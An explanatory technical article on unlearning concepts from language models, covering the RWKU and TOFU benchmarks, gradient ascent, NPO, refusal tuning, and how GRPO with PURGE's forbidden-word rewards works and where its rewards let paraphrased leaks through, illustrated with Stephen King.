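# Reinforcement-learning unlearning with a forgetting reward: how it works and how it fails

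## Unlearning a concept, and why reinforcement learning was tried

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses something it learned, without retraining it from scratch. For large language models, the target is usually a body of knowledge, such as a private person's details, a copyrighted series of novels, or hazardous biology. The European Union's data protection law gives individuals a "right to be forgotten", which motivates much of the research.

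Suppose someone asks a developer to make a model forget Stephen King. King is then the forget target, which is the term for the concept, person or work that the model should be trained to forget. In *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024), which uses the same example, the model should no longer know who wrote *The Shining* but should still know who plays Jack Torrance in the film. It should also know as much as before about J. K. Rowling and every other novelist. Facts like these, which are close to the target but outside it, are called neighbor knowledge.

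Researchers usually write the request down as a division of the training data. The forget set holds the examples that carry the target knowledge, and the retain set holds everything else. Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, express the goal as minimizing

$$-L_f(\theta) + \lambda L_r(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $L_f$ is the prediction error on the forget set, $L_r$ is the error on the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets how much the developer cares about collateral damage.

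### Exact and behavioral unlearning

The strictest definition of "forget" compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the data. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026) defines an unlearning procedure as exact if the parameters it produces have the same probability distribution as those produced by running the original training procedure on the retain set alone. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so the same procedure can produce different parameters each time.

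Retraining on the retain set achieves this by definition, but it's rarely an option because a full training run is enormously expensive and developers may receive many such requests for a deployed model. Even with unlimited computing power, nobody would know what to leave out. A model may have picked up one fact about King from a great many pages, and Jin and colleagues compare finding them all to searching for a needle in a haystack. *RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) treats the true forget set as unobservable, and any forget set that a developer assembles as a partial sample of it. People who work with open models usually have no access to the training corpus.

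In practice, researchers therefore judge unlearning by the model's behavior. They question the model afterward to check that it no longer reveals the target, and they compare its other abilities with the original model's. Zaradoukas and colleagues formalize part of this standard by requiring that the average error on retained material and the average error on unseen material each stay within a small tolerance of the original model's. These conditions limit the damage from unlearning, but an untouched model meets both perfectly, so all the evidence of forgetting has to come from probes about the target.

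Jin and colleagues compared several methods on Llama 3 8B, and a prompt instructing the model to act as if it had forgotten got the best forgetting score, even though it changed no parameters. Behavioral tests of this kind detect suppression, where the model stops saying something, but they don't establish removal, where the model no longer has the knowledge to say it.

### RWKU: forgetting real people

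Jin and colleagues built RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning), a benchmark whose targets are 200 famous people, ranked by Wikipedia page views. An unlearning method gets the target's name and the original model, but no forget set or retain set. To test the result, they had GPT-4 write questions from Wikipedia passages, kept those that Llama 3 8B could answer, and checked the remaining ones by hand, which left 13,131 questions about the targets.

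Some prompts are sentences with a gap, such as "Stephen King was born in ___, Maine." Others are plain questions, such as what pseudonym King has published under (Richard Bachman). More than half are adversarial. These come in nine kinds, which include adding "Sure, here is the answer:" after the question, asking in Spanish, offering multiple choices, and reversing a question so that King is the answer.

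The score for all of these is ROUGE-L recall, which measures how much of the reference answer turns up in the model's answer. It takes the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed, and divides its length by the number of words in the reference. One of the probes asks which school King attended before Lisbon High School, and the reference is "Durham Elementary School". Say the unlearned model replies "He went to Durham Middle School." The longest shared sequence is "Durham … School", so

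$$\text{ROUGE-L recall} = \frac{2 \text{ shared words}}{3 \text{ reference words}} \approx 0.67,$$

or 67 on the scale of 0 to 100 that Jin and colleagues use. Lower is better on the forget probes. A reply of "I do not know the answer" scores 0, and so does a confident invention that shares no words with the reference. The reply "Durham Elementary" also scores 67, although it gives away the fact and "Durham Middle School" gets it wrong. Averaging over many probes smooths out some of this noise, but the number remains a count of shared words.

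Another 11,379 probes cover neighbor knowledge, such as who directed *The Shawshank Redemption*, and a higher score on these is better. The two groups of probes sometimes overlap. Of the seven adversarial examples that Jin and colleagues print for King, two have William Golding as the correct answer, because they ask about *Lord of the Flies* as an influence on King. A model that forgot King but remembered Golding, as requested, would lose points for answering them correctly. Seven examples are weak evidence about nearly 7,000 adversarial probes, but they suggest that users shouldn't want a perfect forget score.

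RWKU also includes membership inference attacks, which try to infer whether a given text was in a model's training data. The main variant computes the model's loss on passages about the target and on unrelated passages. A high loss means that the model assigns the text a low probability. If the model has forgotten King, its loss on the King passages should be well above its loss on the others. This test doesn't depend on the model's answers, so it is a useful check on refusals. Finally, utility tests cover general knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness, factual recall and fluency. The fluency measure is the entropy of word pairs and triples in the output, so it tracks variety of wording more than grammar.

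### TOFU: forgetting people who never existed

RWKU has no retrained model to compare against. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) provides one by using fictitious authors as the targets. The researchers had GPT-4 write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 such authors, then fine-tuned language models on all 4,000 pairs. Since the fine-tuning is the only source of this knowledge, a second copy of the same base model, fine-tuned on the retain set alone, shows how a model behaves when it was never trained on the forgotten authors. The benchmark has three versions, in which the model must forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors.

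To compare the unlearned model with this copy, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio for each question $q$ in the forget set:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\text{average of } P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|} \text{ over five false answers } \hat a}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

Here $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the true answer, and the exponents correct for answer length. For example, the invented author Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction, and one false answer is that she writes romance. A model that learned about her assigns the true answer a much higher probability than the false one, which makes the ratio small. A model that was never trained on information about her has little basis for assigning the true answer a higher probability.

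The unlearned model and the comparison model each produce a distribution of these ratios. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and returns a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. TOFU calls this p-value forget quality. Experimenters usually hope for a low p-value, but here a high one is better because it means the test did not detect a difference between the models. For a model that had learned all the data and had not yet undergone unlearning, the p-value on the largest split was about $2 \times 10^{-19}$.

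Failing to detect a difference doesn't show that there is none, and differences are easier to detect with more questions. The smallest split has 40 questions and the largest has 400, so a high p-value is weaker evidence of no difference on the smallest. TOFU pairs forget quality with model utility, the harmonic mean of nine scores on retained authors, real authors and world facts, which falls sharply if any one score is near zero.

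None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached a p-value of 0.05 on the smallest split. On the larger splits, the models with high forget quality had become unusable. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) has since reported a forget quality of 0.99 on the smallest split. Researchers still use the benchmark, which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the de facto testbed for language-model unlearning.

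The two benchmarks also reflect a disagreement about whom a model should forget. Maini and colleagues doubt that forgetting a global celebrity has a clear meaning, and they expect real requests to come from people who appear in only a few documents. Jin and colleagues chose famous people because they wanted knowledge that many models already have from pretraining. Both choices seem defensible, but success on one benchmark is weak evidence of success on the other. The experiments with King involve a celebrity, the case where knowledge is most widespread and probably hardest to remove.

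### The methods that came before

The table shows results from Jin and colleagues for Llama 3 8B before unlearning and after each of three methods, averaged over 100 targets. All three methods updated every parameter. The researchers fixed the random seed and reported no error bars, so small differences are weak evidence.

| | Gap sentences (lower is better) | Questions (lower is better) | Adversarial (lower is better) | Neighbor knowledge (higher is better) | Loss on target passages (higher is better) |
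|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 90.7 | 226.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 | 79.0 | 258.6 |
| NPO | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 72.6 | 278.9 |
| Refusal tuning | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 67.4 | 222.7 |

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the model's loss on a text instead of lowering it, which makes the text less likely. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, applied it to particular token sequences and reported little or no harm to general language modeling. But the loss has no upper limit, because the probability of a text can always shrink further, and each step may also make other text with the same words and grammar less likely. Maini and colleagues, who tried to make models forget entire authors, saw them produce gibberish after as few as two passes over the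 forget set, even with methods that added a retain-set term to gradient ascent. One answer about an author's future plans degenerated into "running running running". Jin and colleagues found that gradient ascent began to break the model when they removed 30 people at once.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) keeps the downward push but makes it fade. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) presents it as a drop-in fix for gradient ascent. It adapts a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and keeps only the worse ones. Let $r$ be the probability that the current model gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss for that answer is then

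$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right),$$

with $\beta$ a positive constant. Its slope with respect to the answer's log-probability is $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start $r = 1$ and the slope is 1, the same as in gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, by the time the answer has fallen to a tenth of its original probability, the slope is down to 0.18. The loss can never go below zero, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes NPO's greater stability to this kind of lower bound.

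NPO's fading push may also stop too early. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) finds that, on TOFU, gradient ascent removes the targeted data more strongly than NPO does. The table shows the opposite order on RWKU, so this weakness probably depends on the setting. A more general problem is that NPO, like gradient ascent, specifies only what the model should not say. Jin and colleagues observed that models trained with either method tend to give wrong answers about the target. NPO also lowered the Llama model's score on a general trivia test from 53.5 to 41.2.

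Refusal tuning, which Jin and colleagues call rejection tuning, does specify a reply. The developer collects questions about the target, attaches "I do not know the answer" to each, and fine-tunes the model on the result. This gives the lowest score in the table on direct questions, but it barely affects the gap sentences, and the loss on passages about the target does not change. The model seems to have learned to decline things that look like questions about King and to have kept the knowledge, which another format can still draw out. The refusals also spread to neighbor knowledge, where scores on direct questions fell from 85.3 to 45.6. On a smaller model, Phi-3 Mini, refusal tuning did almost nothing.

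All of these methods train the model on text fixed in advance, either to avoid it or to repeat it. None of them checks what the model generates in place of the old answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that the resulting stilted or broken answers are a security problem as well as a nuisance, because an attacker can infer from them that something has been unlearned and roughly where to look for it.

### From toxicity scores to verifiable rewards

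In reinforcement learning, the model generates completions, which are whole answers to a prompt. Each completion gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) used this method to make GPT-2 unlearn toxic language. Reinforcement learning suited the task because it needs only a score for each finished text, and a toxicity detector can provide that score but not a gradient for adjusting the model.

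In each round of Quark, the model writes completions and the detector scores them. Quark sorts all the scored text into five equal bands, from most to least toxic, and puts a marker for the band in front of each prompt. The model then trains on this text in the ordinary way, so it learns what kind of text follows each marker. A KL penalty discourages it from moving far from the original model. In the next round, and when the model is in use, the prompt carries the marker for the least toxic band.

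The researchers sampled 25 completions per prompt. The chance that at least one was toxic fell from 52% to 3.5%. Perplexity, a measure of how odd the text looks to a larger model, rose only from 11.3 to 12.5. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement-learning method that Lu and colleagues used for comparison, got the chance down to 4.4% with a perplexity of 14.3. (Li and colleagues describe Quark as using PPO, which is a mistake.)

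Quark changes how a model tends to write, though, whereas unlearning King means removing a body of facts. Quark also isn't designed to remove the model's ability to write toxic text. It trains on every band, so the model keeps learning to write such text whenever the marker for the most toxic band comes first.

DeMem, from 2023, came closer to addressing memorized content. Li and colleagues describe a reward that rises as a completion becomes less similar to the memorized text, and the model learns to paraphrase while keeping the meaning. This suits a developer worried about verbatim copying, but it doesn't help a model unlearn King, because a paraphrase of "Richard Bachman was King's pen name" still leaks the fact.

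From 2025, researchers changed the source of the reward. Developers of reasoning models had shown that reinforcement learning works well when a program can check the result, as with a mathematics answer or a piece of code. Zaradoukas and colleagues contrast such verifiable rewards with learned reward models, which inherit noise from human ratings and which a model can learn to exploit. Researchers then looked for ways to check forgetting with a program. RULE mainly rewards the model for refusing questions about the target and answering similar questions about other people. PURGE, the method of Zaradoukas and colleagues, rewards completions that avoid a list of words connected with the target.

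A check like this removes the need for a separate reward model or ideal replies written in advance. It can also reward the model for keeping its neighbor knowledge, by scoring answers to questions that it should still answer. Because the candidates are the model's own sentences, there's some reason to hope that the ones it rewards will read naturally. Zaradoukas and colleagues describe the removal of specific data as "directly measurable". That is true of the words in a completion, but whether it's true of the knowledge behind them depends on what else the model could have said.

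## How one score per answer changes the model

A check for forbidden words gives one number to a whole completion, but a language model produces the completion one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training therefore needs a rule that turns the number into changes in token probabilities. PURGE uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO and used it to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a competition mathematics benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7%.

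Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a probability distribution over the completions to each prompt. To improve the policy, the developer has to know whether a score is good or bad for that prompt, since some questions are much easier to answer without leaking than others. PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the expected score. GRPO drops this network and compares each completion's score with the average for a group of completions to the same prompt. A completion's standing then depends on the others in its group, so developers often sample far more completions per prompt than with PPO, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), and the mathematics experiments used 64.

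### Eight answers and their advantages

Suppose the prompt asks what pseudonym Stephen King has published under, and the model generates eight completions. Six name Richard Bachman. The other two are "He has used a pen name for some of his books" and "I'm not sure." The forgetting reward, which scores how well a completion avoids the target, is 1 for these two and 0 for the six that name Bachman.

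The advantage of completion $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is the completion's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all $G$ completions in the group. Here the mean is $2/8 = 0.25$ and the population standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$, so

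$$A_{\text{avoids}} = \frac{1 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx +1.73, \qquad A_{\text{leaks}} = \frac{0 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx -0.58.$$

(Some programs divide by seven instead of eight when they compute the variance, which gives advantages of +1.62 and −0.54.) Training raises the probability of completions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. The advantages always add to zero, so the two large positive ones balance the six small negative ones.

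Only the pattern of rewards matters. If the scores were 10 and 0, or 0.2 and 0.1, the advantages would be the same. With rewards of 0 and 1, they depend only on how many of the eight completions avoid the target:

| Completions that avoid the target | Advantage if it avoids | Advantage if it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 of 8 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
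| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

The rarer outcome gets the larger advantage. This helps early in training, when most answers leak, because the update strongly reinforces a single good one. Dividing by a small standard deviation also introduces a bias, since it inflates the advantages in groups whose rewards barely differ. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists this bias among the method's trade-offs.

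If all eight completions leak, or none does, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. Only groups whose rewards differ, called active groups, provide a training signal about the target.

### The probability ratio and the clip

Generating completions is slow, so developers may take several gradient steps on one batch. After the first step, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the completions. GRPO corrects for this with a ratio for each token:

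$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}.$$

$q$ is the prompt, $o_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token of completion $i$, and $o_{i,<t}$ are the tokens before it. $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the copy that generated the completions. As *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) explains, weighting each advantage by this ratio gives an update that approximates training on fresh samples from the current model.

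The correction becomes unreliable when the two models drift apart, so GRPO takes a safeguard from PPO. Each token contributes

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

to the quantity that training maximizes. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest end of the range.

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token from one of the two completions that avoid the target contributes 1.73 at a ratio of 1 and 2.08 at a ratio of 1.2. At 1.3 it still contributes 2.08, so making the token even more likely on this batch gains nothing. For a token from a leaking completion, the gain stops once the ratio falls to 0.8. The minimum matters when a token's probability has moved the wrong way. If a rewarded token's ratio has dropped to 0.7, the formula uses 0.7 rather than 0.8, so the gradient stays nonzero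 and pushes the token's probability back up.

The clip doesn't strictly limit how much the model can change. All tokens share the same parameters, so an update on one token can push another token's ratio outside the clipping range. The ratio also returns to 1 with each new batch, so many small reductions can bring a token's probability close to zero. On the first gradient step after sampling, every ratio is exactly 1 and the clip has no effect. The experiments in *DeepSeekMath* took only one step per batch, so the clip never affected them.

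### The KL penalty

GRPO's KL penalty, like Quark's, compares the model with a reference, which is usually the model as it was before this training. For each token, GRPO estimates the difference as

$$k_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1,$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the probabilities that the reference model and the current model give to that token. The estimate is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. If the current model has halved a token's probability, it is $2 - \log 2 - 1 \approx 0.31$, and if the model has doubled it, about 0.19. For tokens sampled from the current model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ averages 1, so the first and last terms cancel on average. What remains is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is the definition of the KL divergence.

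The full objective is then

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{S_1 + \dots + S_G}{G}\right], \qquad S_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\left(m_{i,t} - \beta\, k_{i,t}\right).$$

Here $m_{i,t}$ is the token's clipped contribution, the minimum defined above, and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. $S_i$ is the average of the clipped contribution minus the weighted penalty over the $|o_i|$ tokens of completion $i$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and sampled groups. An optimizer updates $\theta$ to increase $J$, and then the next batch begins. GRPO subtracts the KL penalty directly from the objective, whereas PPO usually subtracts it from the reward. GRPO's approach keeps the advantages simple to compute.

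How strong is the penalty? *DeepSeekMath* shows that, on the first step after sampling, the push on a token's log-probability is proportional to

$$A_i + \beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1\right).$$

PURGE's default is $\beta = 0.001$. For a token in one of the six leaking completions, where $A_i = -0.58$, the advantage and penalty terms balance only when the token has fallen to about 1/578 of its reference probability. With the value of 0.04 from the mathematics experiments, they would balance at about 1/15. For a rewarded token, the penalty's downward pull can never exceed $\beta$, so it can't cancel an advantage of +1.73. The penalty therefore only weakly restrains the update in an active group. When all eight completions get the same reward, the penalty is the only term left, and it pulls the model back toward the reference.

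In PURGE's published algorithm, an outer loop also replaces the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with the current policy at the start of each pass, so after the first pass the penalty discourages only changes made since the last replacement. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up comparison of rewards, describes the reference as a frozen copy of the original model. The difference matters if training runs for more than one pass, because small permitted changes can add up to a large one.

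Some recent versions of GRPO leave the penalty out. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits it for mathematical reasoning with tools, and *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* does so for simplicity and to save memory. Omitting it seems riskier in unlearning, where the developer wants most of the model to stay as it was. But PURGE's penalty covers only the tokens in answers to the training questions, which are all about the target, so it doesn't directly measure drift on questions about J. K. Rowling.

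### Equal credit for every token

The advantage $A_i$ has no token index, so each token of "King published several novels as Richard Bachman" gets −0.58, including "several" and "novels", and each token of "I'm not sure" gets +1.73. The update therefore contains no information about which words leaked. PPO's second network can give every token its own advantage, whereas GRPO gives all of them the same credit whatever they contributed, as *FIPO* (2026) notes.

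The model can still learn which words to avoid, because the pushes partly cancel across completions. Suppose all eight completions have the same length. The two rewarded ones and three of the leaking ones begin with "He", and the other three leaking ones begin with "King". The net push on "He" is $2(1.73) - 3(0.58) \approx +1.73$, even though most of the completions that begin with it leak. The net push on "King" is −1.73. If all eight began with the same word, the net push on it would be zero. Later words follow different beginnings, so their pushes cancel less exactly, and the model needs many groups to distinguish the leaking words from the harmless ones around them.

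Completions usually differ in length, and the factor $1/|o_i|$ gives each token in a shorter completion a stronger push. In a rewarded answer of 4 tokens, each token gets a push of $1.73/4 \approx 0.43$, compared with 0.043 in one of 40 tokens. A curt "I'm not sure" therefore gets a stronger push per token than a long, useful answer that also avoids the target. Among answers that leak the target, the long ones get a weaker push per token.

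In *DeepSeekMath*, a variant that scored each reasoning step separately did better than the variant with one score per answer. A similar variant would be easy to build for forgetting, because a program that finds "Richard Bachman" in a completion can also report its position. PURGE discards the position. Zaradoukas and colleagues present this as an advantage, arguing that penalties on entire completions teach the model to avoid the contexts in which forbidden names arise as well as the names themselves. This is plausible, since a penalty on the name alone would leave "published several novels as" intact, and the model would have to finish the sentence with some other name. But their experiments compare PURGE only with other unlearning methods, not with a token-level version of itself, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

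### PURGE from the questions to the update

Zaradoukas and colleagues presented PURGE, short for Policy Unlearning through Relative Group Erasure, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They designed it for RWKU, which supplies no forget set, so the method first builds a list of forbidden words and phrases.

The questions come from RWKU's refusal tuning, for which Jin and colleagues had the model itself write them. PURGE uses these questions without the refusals. The original model answers each question, and PURGE's researchers give GPT-4 the answers and the target's name. They ask it to extract up to 100 names, titles, places and other items that single out the target, such as pseudonyms and film adaptations, and to skip generic words like "book" and "author". They then check the list by hand and keep the 50 most descriptive entries.

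The answers matter because they show what this particular model knows. If the model doesn't mention a fact in its answers, that fact may never reach the list, and Zaradoukas and colleagues acknowledge that missing items can leave the forgetting incomplete. To see how much depends on GPT-4, they repeated the extraction for King with five other language models. They concluded that the results were stable, but the scores vary quite a bit. On the gap sentences about King, where lower is better, recall ranged from 26.8 with DeepSeek R1's list to 46.4 with the lists from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3. DeepSeek R1's list also had the lowest score on gap sentences about neighbor knowledge, 46.7, compared with 70.0 for Claude's. With only one target, some of this could be chance, but the choice of words seems to affect both how much the model forgets and what else it loses.

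With the list $F$ in place, the reward for a completion $y$ is

$$\varphi(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ contains no entry of } F,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An entry of several words counts only if all of them appear in the answer. In Zaradoukas and colleagues' example, the list contains "rich man", and an answer containing only "man" still gets a reward of 1. An answer with one forbidden entry gets the same reward as an answer with ten. The graded rewards in the follow-up address this limitation.

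Training then repeats these steps:

1. Save a copy of the current policy as the reference for the KL penalty.
2. Draw a batch of questions and save another copy of the policy as $\pi_{\text{old}}$.
3. Sample a group of completions to each question from $\pi_{\text{old}}$.
4. Give each completion a reward of 0 or 1 and compute the advantages within its group.
5. Take one or more gradient steps that increase the GRPO objective.
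6. Return to step 2 for the next batch, and to step 1 when the pass is complete.

In the follow-up, Zaradoukas and colleagues list the default settings as eight completions per group, a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2, and up to 1,500 training steps. These experiments use Phi-3 Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. GPT-4 is not used in the training loop. Once the list exists, scoring a completion is a text search, which takes little compute and gives the same result every time.

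### What the 46-fold saving counts

The PURGE abstract claims that the method uses up to 46 times fewer tokens per target than leading methods. This figure compares the sizes of the methods' starting datasets. Zaradoukas and colleagues used Phi-3 Mini's tokenizer to count the tokens in the relevant text from each method's forget-set files.

Gradient ascent and NPO each use 298,067 tokens per target. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer an invented description of the target to a true one, so it needs two texts per example and uses 615,585 tokens. PURGE reportedly uses 46 times fewer tokens than DPO and 22 times fewer than NPO, which implies about 13,400 per target. Refusal tuning uses only 1.2 times as many tokens as PURGE, as expected, since the two methods use the same questions.

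The count leaves out the completions that PURGE generates during training, although these are the text that the model actually learns from. Suppose that each of 1,500 steps uses one question, with eight completions of 50 tokens. Training then involves

$$1{,}500 \times 8 \times 50 = 600{,}000$$

generated tokens. The comparison methods ran for three epochs (passes over the data), so DPO processed about 1.8 million tokens and NPO about 0.9 million. On these assumptions, PURGE's advantage over DPO shrinks from 46-fold to about 3-fold, and longer answers or more questions per step would reduce it further. Generated tokens also cost more than stored ones, because the model has to produce them one after another and can process stored text in parallel.

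The amount of computation also depends on the number of passes over the forget set. Zaradoukas and colleagues say that a smaller forget set needs more epochs to reach NPO's level of forgetting, but their table of epochs and learning rates lists only the comparison methods, not PURGE. The 46-fold figure is therefore good evidence that a developer needs to prepare much less text, but weak evidence about how much computation the method needs.

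### How the signal differs from gradient ascent

Gradient ascent needs a text to push down, whereas GRPO needs only questions and a way to score the answers. *DeepSeekMath* offers a useful way to compare training methods, by writing their updates in a common form:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} c_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right].$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in parameter space that makes a token more likely, and $c_t$ sets the size and sign of the step. In ordinary fine-tuning, including refusal tuning, the text is fixed and $c_t = 1$. In gradient ascent, the text is the forget corpus and $c_t = -1$. In GRPO, the text is the model's latest answers, and $c_t$ is the advantage plus the small KL term.

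Gradient ascent can also use the model's own writing as its forget corpus. Jin and colleagues ran it on descriptions of each target written by the original model, and compared this with running it on Wikipedia text. On Llama 3 8B, the average score on the forget probes was almost the same with both corpora (41.9 and 41.4), but the model kept more neighbor knowledge when trained on its own text (79.0 against 68.1). On Phi-3 Mini, the model's own text lowered the forget score to 21.6, against 42.2 with Wikipedia, but neighbor knowledge was about four points lower. The researchers suggest that self-written text is closer to what the model has memorized. These results give some support to training on a model's own answers, with or without reinforcement learning.

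But the model wrote that corpus before training began, and the corpus never changes. Gradient ascent keeps lowering the probability of "Richard Bachman was King's pen name" after the model has stopped saying it. With GRPO, once all eight answers avoid the listed words, the advantages are zero and the reward stops changing the model. If the model starts to leak in a new way that uses listed words, the next batch contains the new leak and training can penalize it.

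GRPO also makes some text more likely. The positive advantages of rewarded answers offset much of the downward push on ordinary words such as "was" and "the", which doesn't happen in gradient ascent. The same mechanism can make false answers more likely, because the reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is true. One PURGE-trained model named Ernest Hemingway's *The Sun Also Rises* as King's first published novel.

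Some evidence from mathematics suggests that fresh samples help. *DeepSeekMath* compared two versions of a simpler method that trains only on correct answers. One version sampled its answers from the starting model, and the other sampled them from the model as it changed. They performed similarly at first, but the version with fresh answers performed clearly better later in training, when the two models' answers had diverged. The result may not carry over to forgetting, though the reason for it seems general.

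In the same experiments, GRPO made the most common answer among many samples correct more often, but it did not improve the chance that at least one sample was correct. Training seems to have made good answers more frequent without teaching the model new ones. If unlearning works the same way, GRPO can promote only target-free answers that the model already gives occasionally, and the old answers may become rare without disappearing.

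## Rewards that look for forbidden words

GRPO makes an answer more common when it scores better than the rest of its group, so what a model learns to say in place of a forgotten fact depends on how the reward ranks its answers. PURGE and its follow-up use lexical rewards, which score a completion only by its matches with a list of words and phrases. Let $m_j$ be the number of times entry $j$ occurs in the completion. The reward can depend only on these counts and fixed information about the entries, such as their importance, so two completions with the same counts always get the same reward. In the follow-up, Zaradoukas and colleagues call such rewards verifiable because a program can compute them without the original training data.

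### Binary, exponential and PageRank rewards

PURGE's binary reward, which is 1 if every count is zero and 0 otherwise, is the simplest lexical reward. The follow-up tests whether giving partial credit speeds up training. Its first alternative is the exponential reward,

$$\exp(-m/\tau),$$

where $m$ is the total number of matches and $\tau$ is a positive constant. With $\tau = 0.5$, one match lowers the reward from 1 to 0.135, and a second lowers it to 0.018. Repetitions count too, so an answer that says "Stephen King" five times scores lower than one that reveals two different facts once each.

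The PageRank reward weights each entry by how close it is to the target. It is named after Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. Zaradoukas and colleagues first run every entry through a sentence encoder, a model that turns phrases with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. They then build a graph with one node per entry. They link each entry to its nearest neighbors, provided the cosine similarity is at least 0.5, and use the similarity as the link's weight.

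The importance of an entry comes from a random walk on this graph. Imagine a walker who starts at "Stephen King". At each step, the walker follows a link with probability 0.85, choosing heavier links more often, and otherwise jumps back to "Stephen King". The share of time that the walker spends at each entry, in the long run, is the entry's score. In symbols, the vector of scores $s$ satisfies

$$s = 0.85\, P^{\mathsf T} s + 0.15\, e,$$

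where $P$ holds the probabilities of moving from one entry to another, and $e$ is 1 for "Stephen King" and 0 for everything else. Dividing all the scores by the largest one gives weights $w_j$ between 0 and 1, with a weight of 1 for King himself. In the follow-up's graph, *The Shining* and *The Stand* come next. The reward is

$$\max\Big(0,\ 1 - \sum_{j:\, m_j > 0} w_j\Big),$$

so each entry counts once, however often it occurs.

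This assumes that entries similar to "Stephen King" reveal the most about him. That's doubtful for a pen name, because "Richard Bachman" looks like any other man's name unless the encoder has learned the connection. If no chain of links leads from "Stephen King" to an entry, the walker never reaches it, so its weight is zero and the model can use it without penalty.

### Four answers about Stephen King

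Suppose the prompt asks what Stephen King is known for. The list contains "Stephen King", "Carrie", "The Shining", "Richard Bachman" and "Misery" (one of his novels), and the matching ignores capital letters. For the PageRank reward, suppose the weights are 1 for King, 0.9 for *Carrie* and *The Shining*, and 0.1 for the other two. (Zaradoukas and colleagues use 0.9 and 0.1 for central and peripheral entries in their own example.) The table shows each reward, followed by the advantage the completion would get if these four completions made up a group.

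| Completion | Matches | Binary | Exponential, $\tau = 0.5$ | PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stephen King wrote *Carrie* and *The Shining*." | 3 | 0 (−0.58) | 0.002 (−0.79) | 0 (−1.72) |
| "He also published novels as Richard Bachman." | 1 | 0 (−0.58) | 0.135 (−0.46) | 0.9 (+0.49) |
| "He's a novelist from the northeasternmost US state whose first book is about a bullied girl with telekinesis." | 0 | 1 (+1.73) | 1 (+1.72) | 1 (+0.74) |
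| "Horror fiction often explores fear and human misery." | 1 | 0 (−0.58) | 0.135 (−0.46) | 0.9 (+0.49) |

The answer about the bullied girl reveals King's home state and the plot of *Carrie*, yet it gets the highest score under all three rewards, so training would make it more common. The sentence about horror fiction is a broad-topic answer, which says something useful about the surrounding subject without revealing anything specific to King. It's arguably the best of the four, but it scores no higher than the answer that reveals his pen name.

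Unlike the binary reward, the graded rewards can also reinforce an answer that leaks. Under the PageRank reward, the pen-name answer has a positive advantage because the first answer in the group is so much worse, so the update would make the pen-name answer more likely even though it leaks.

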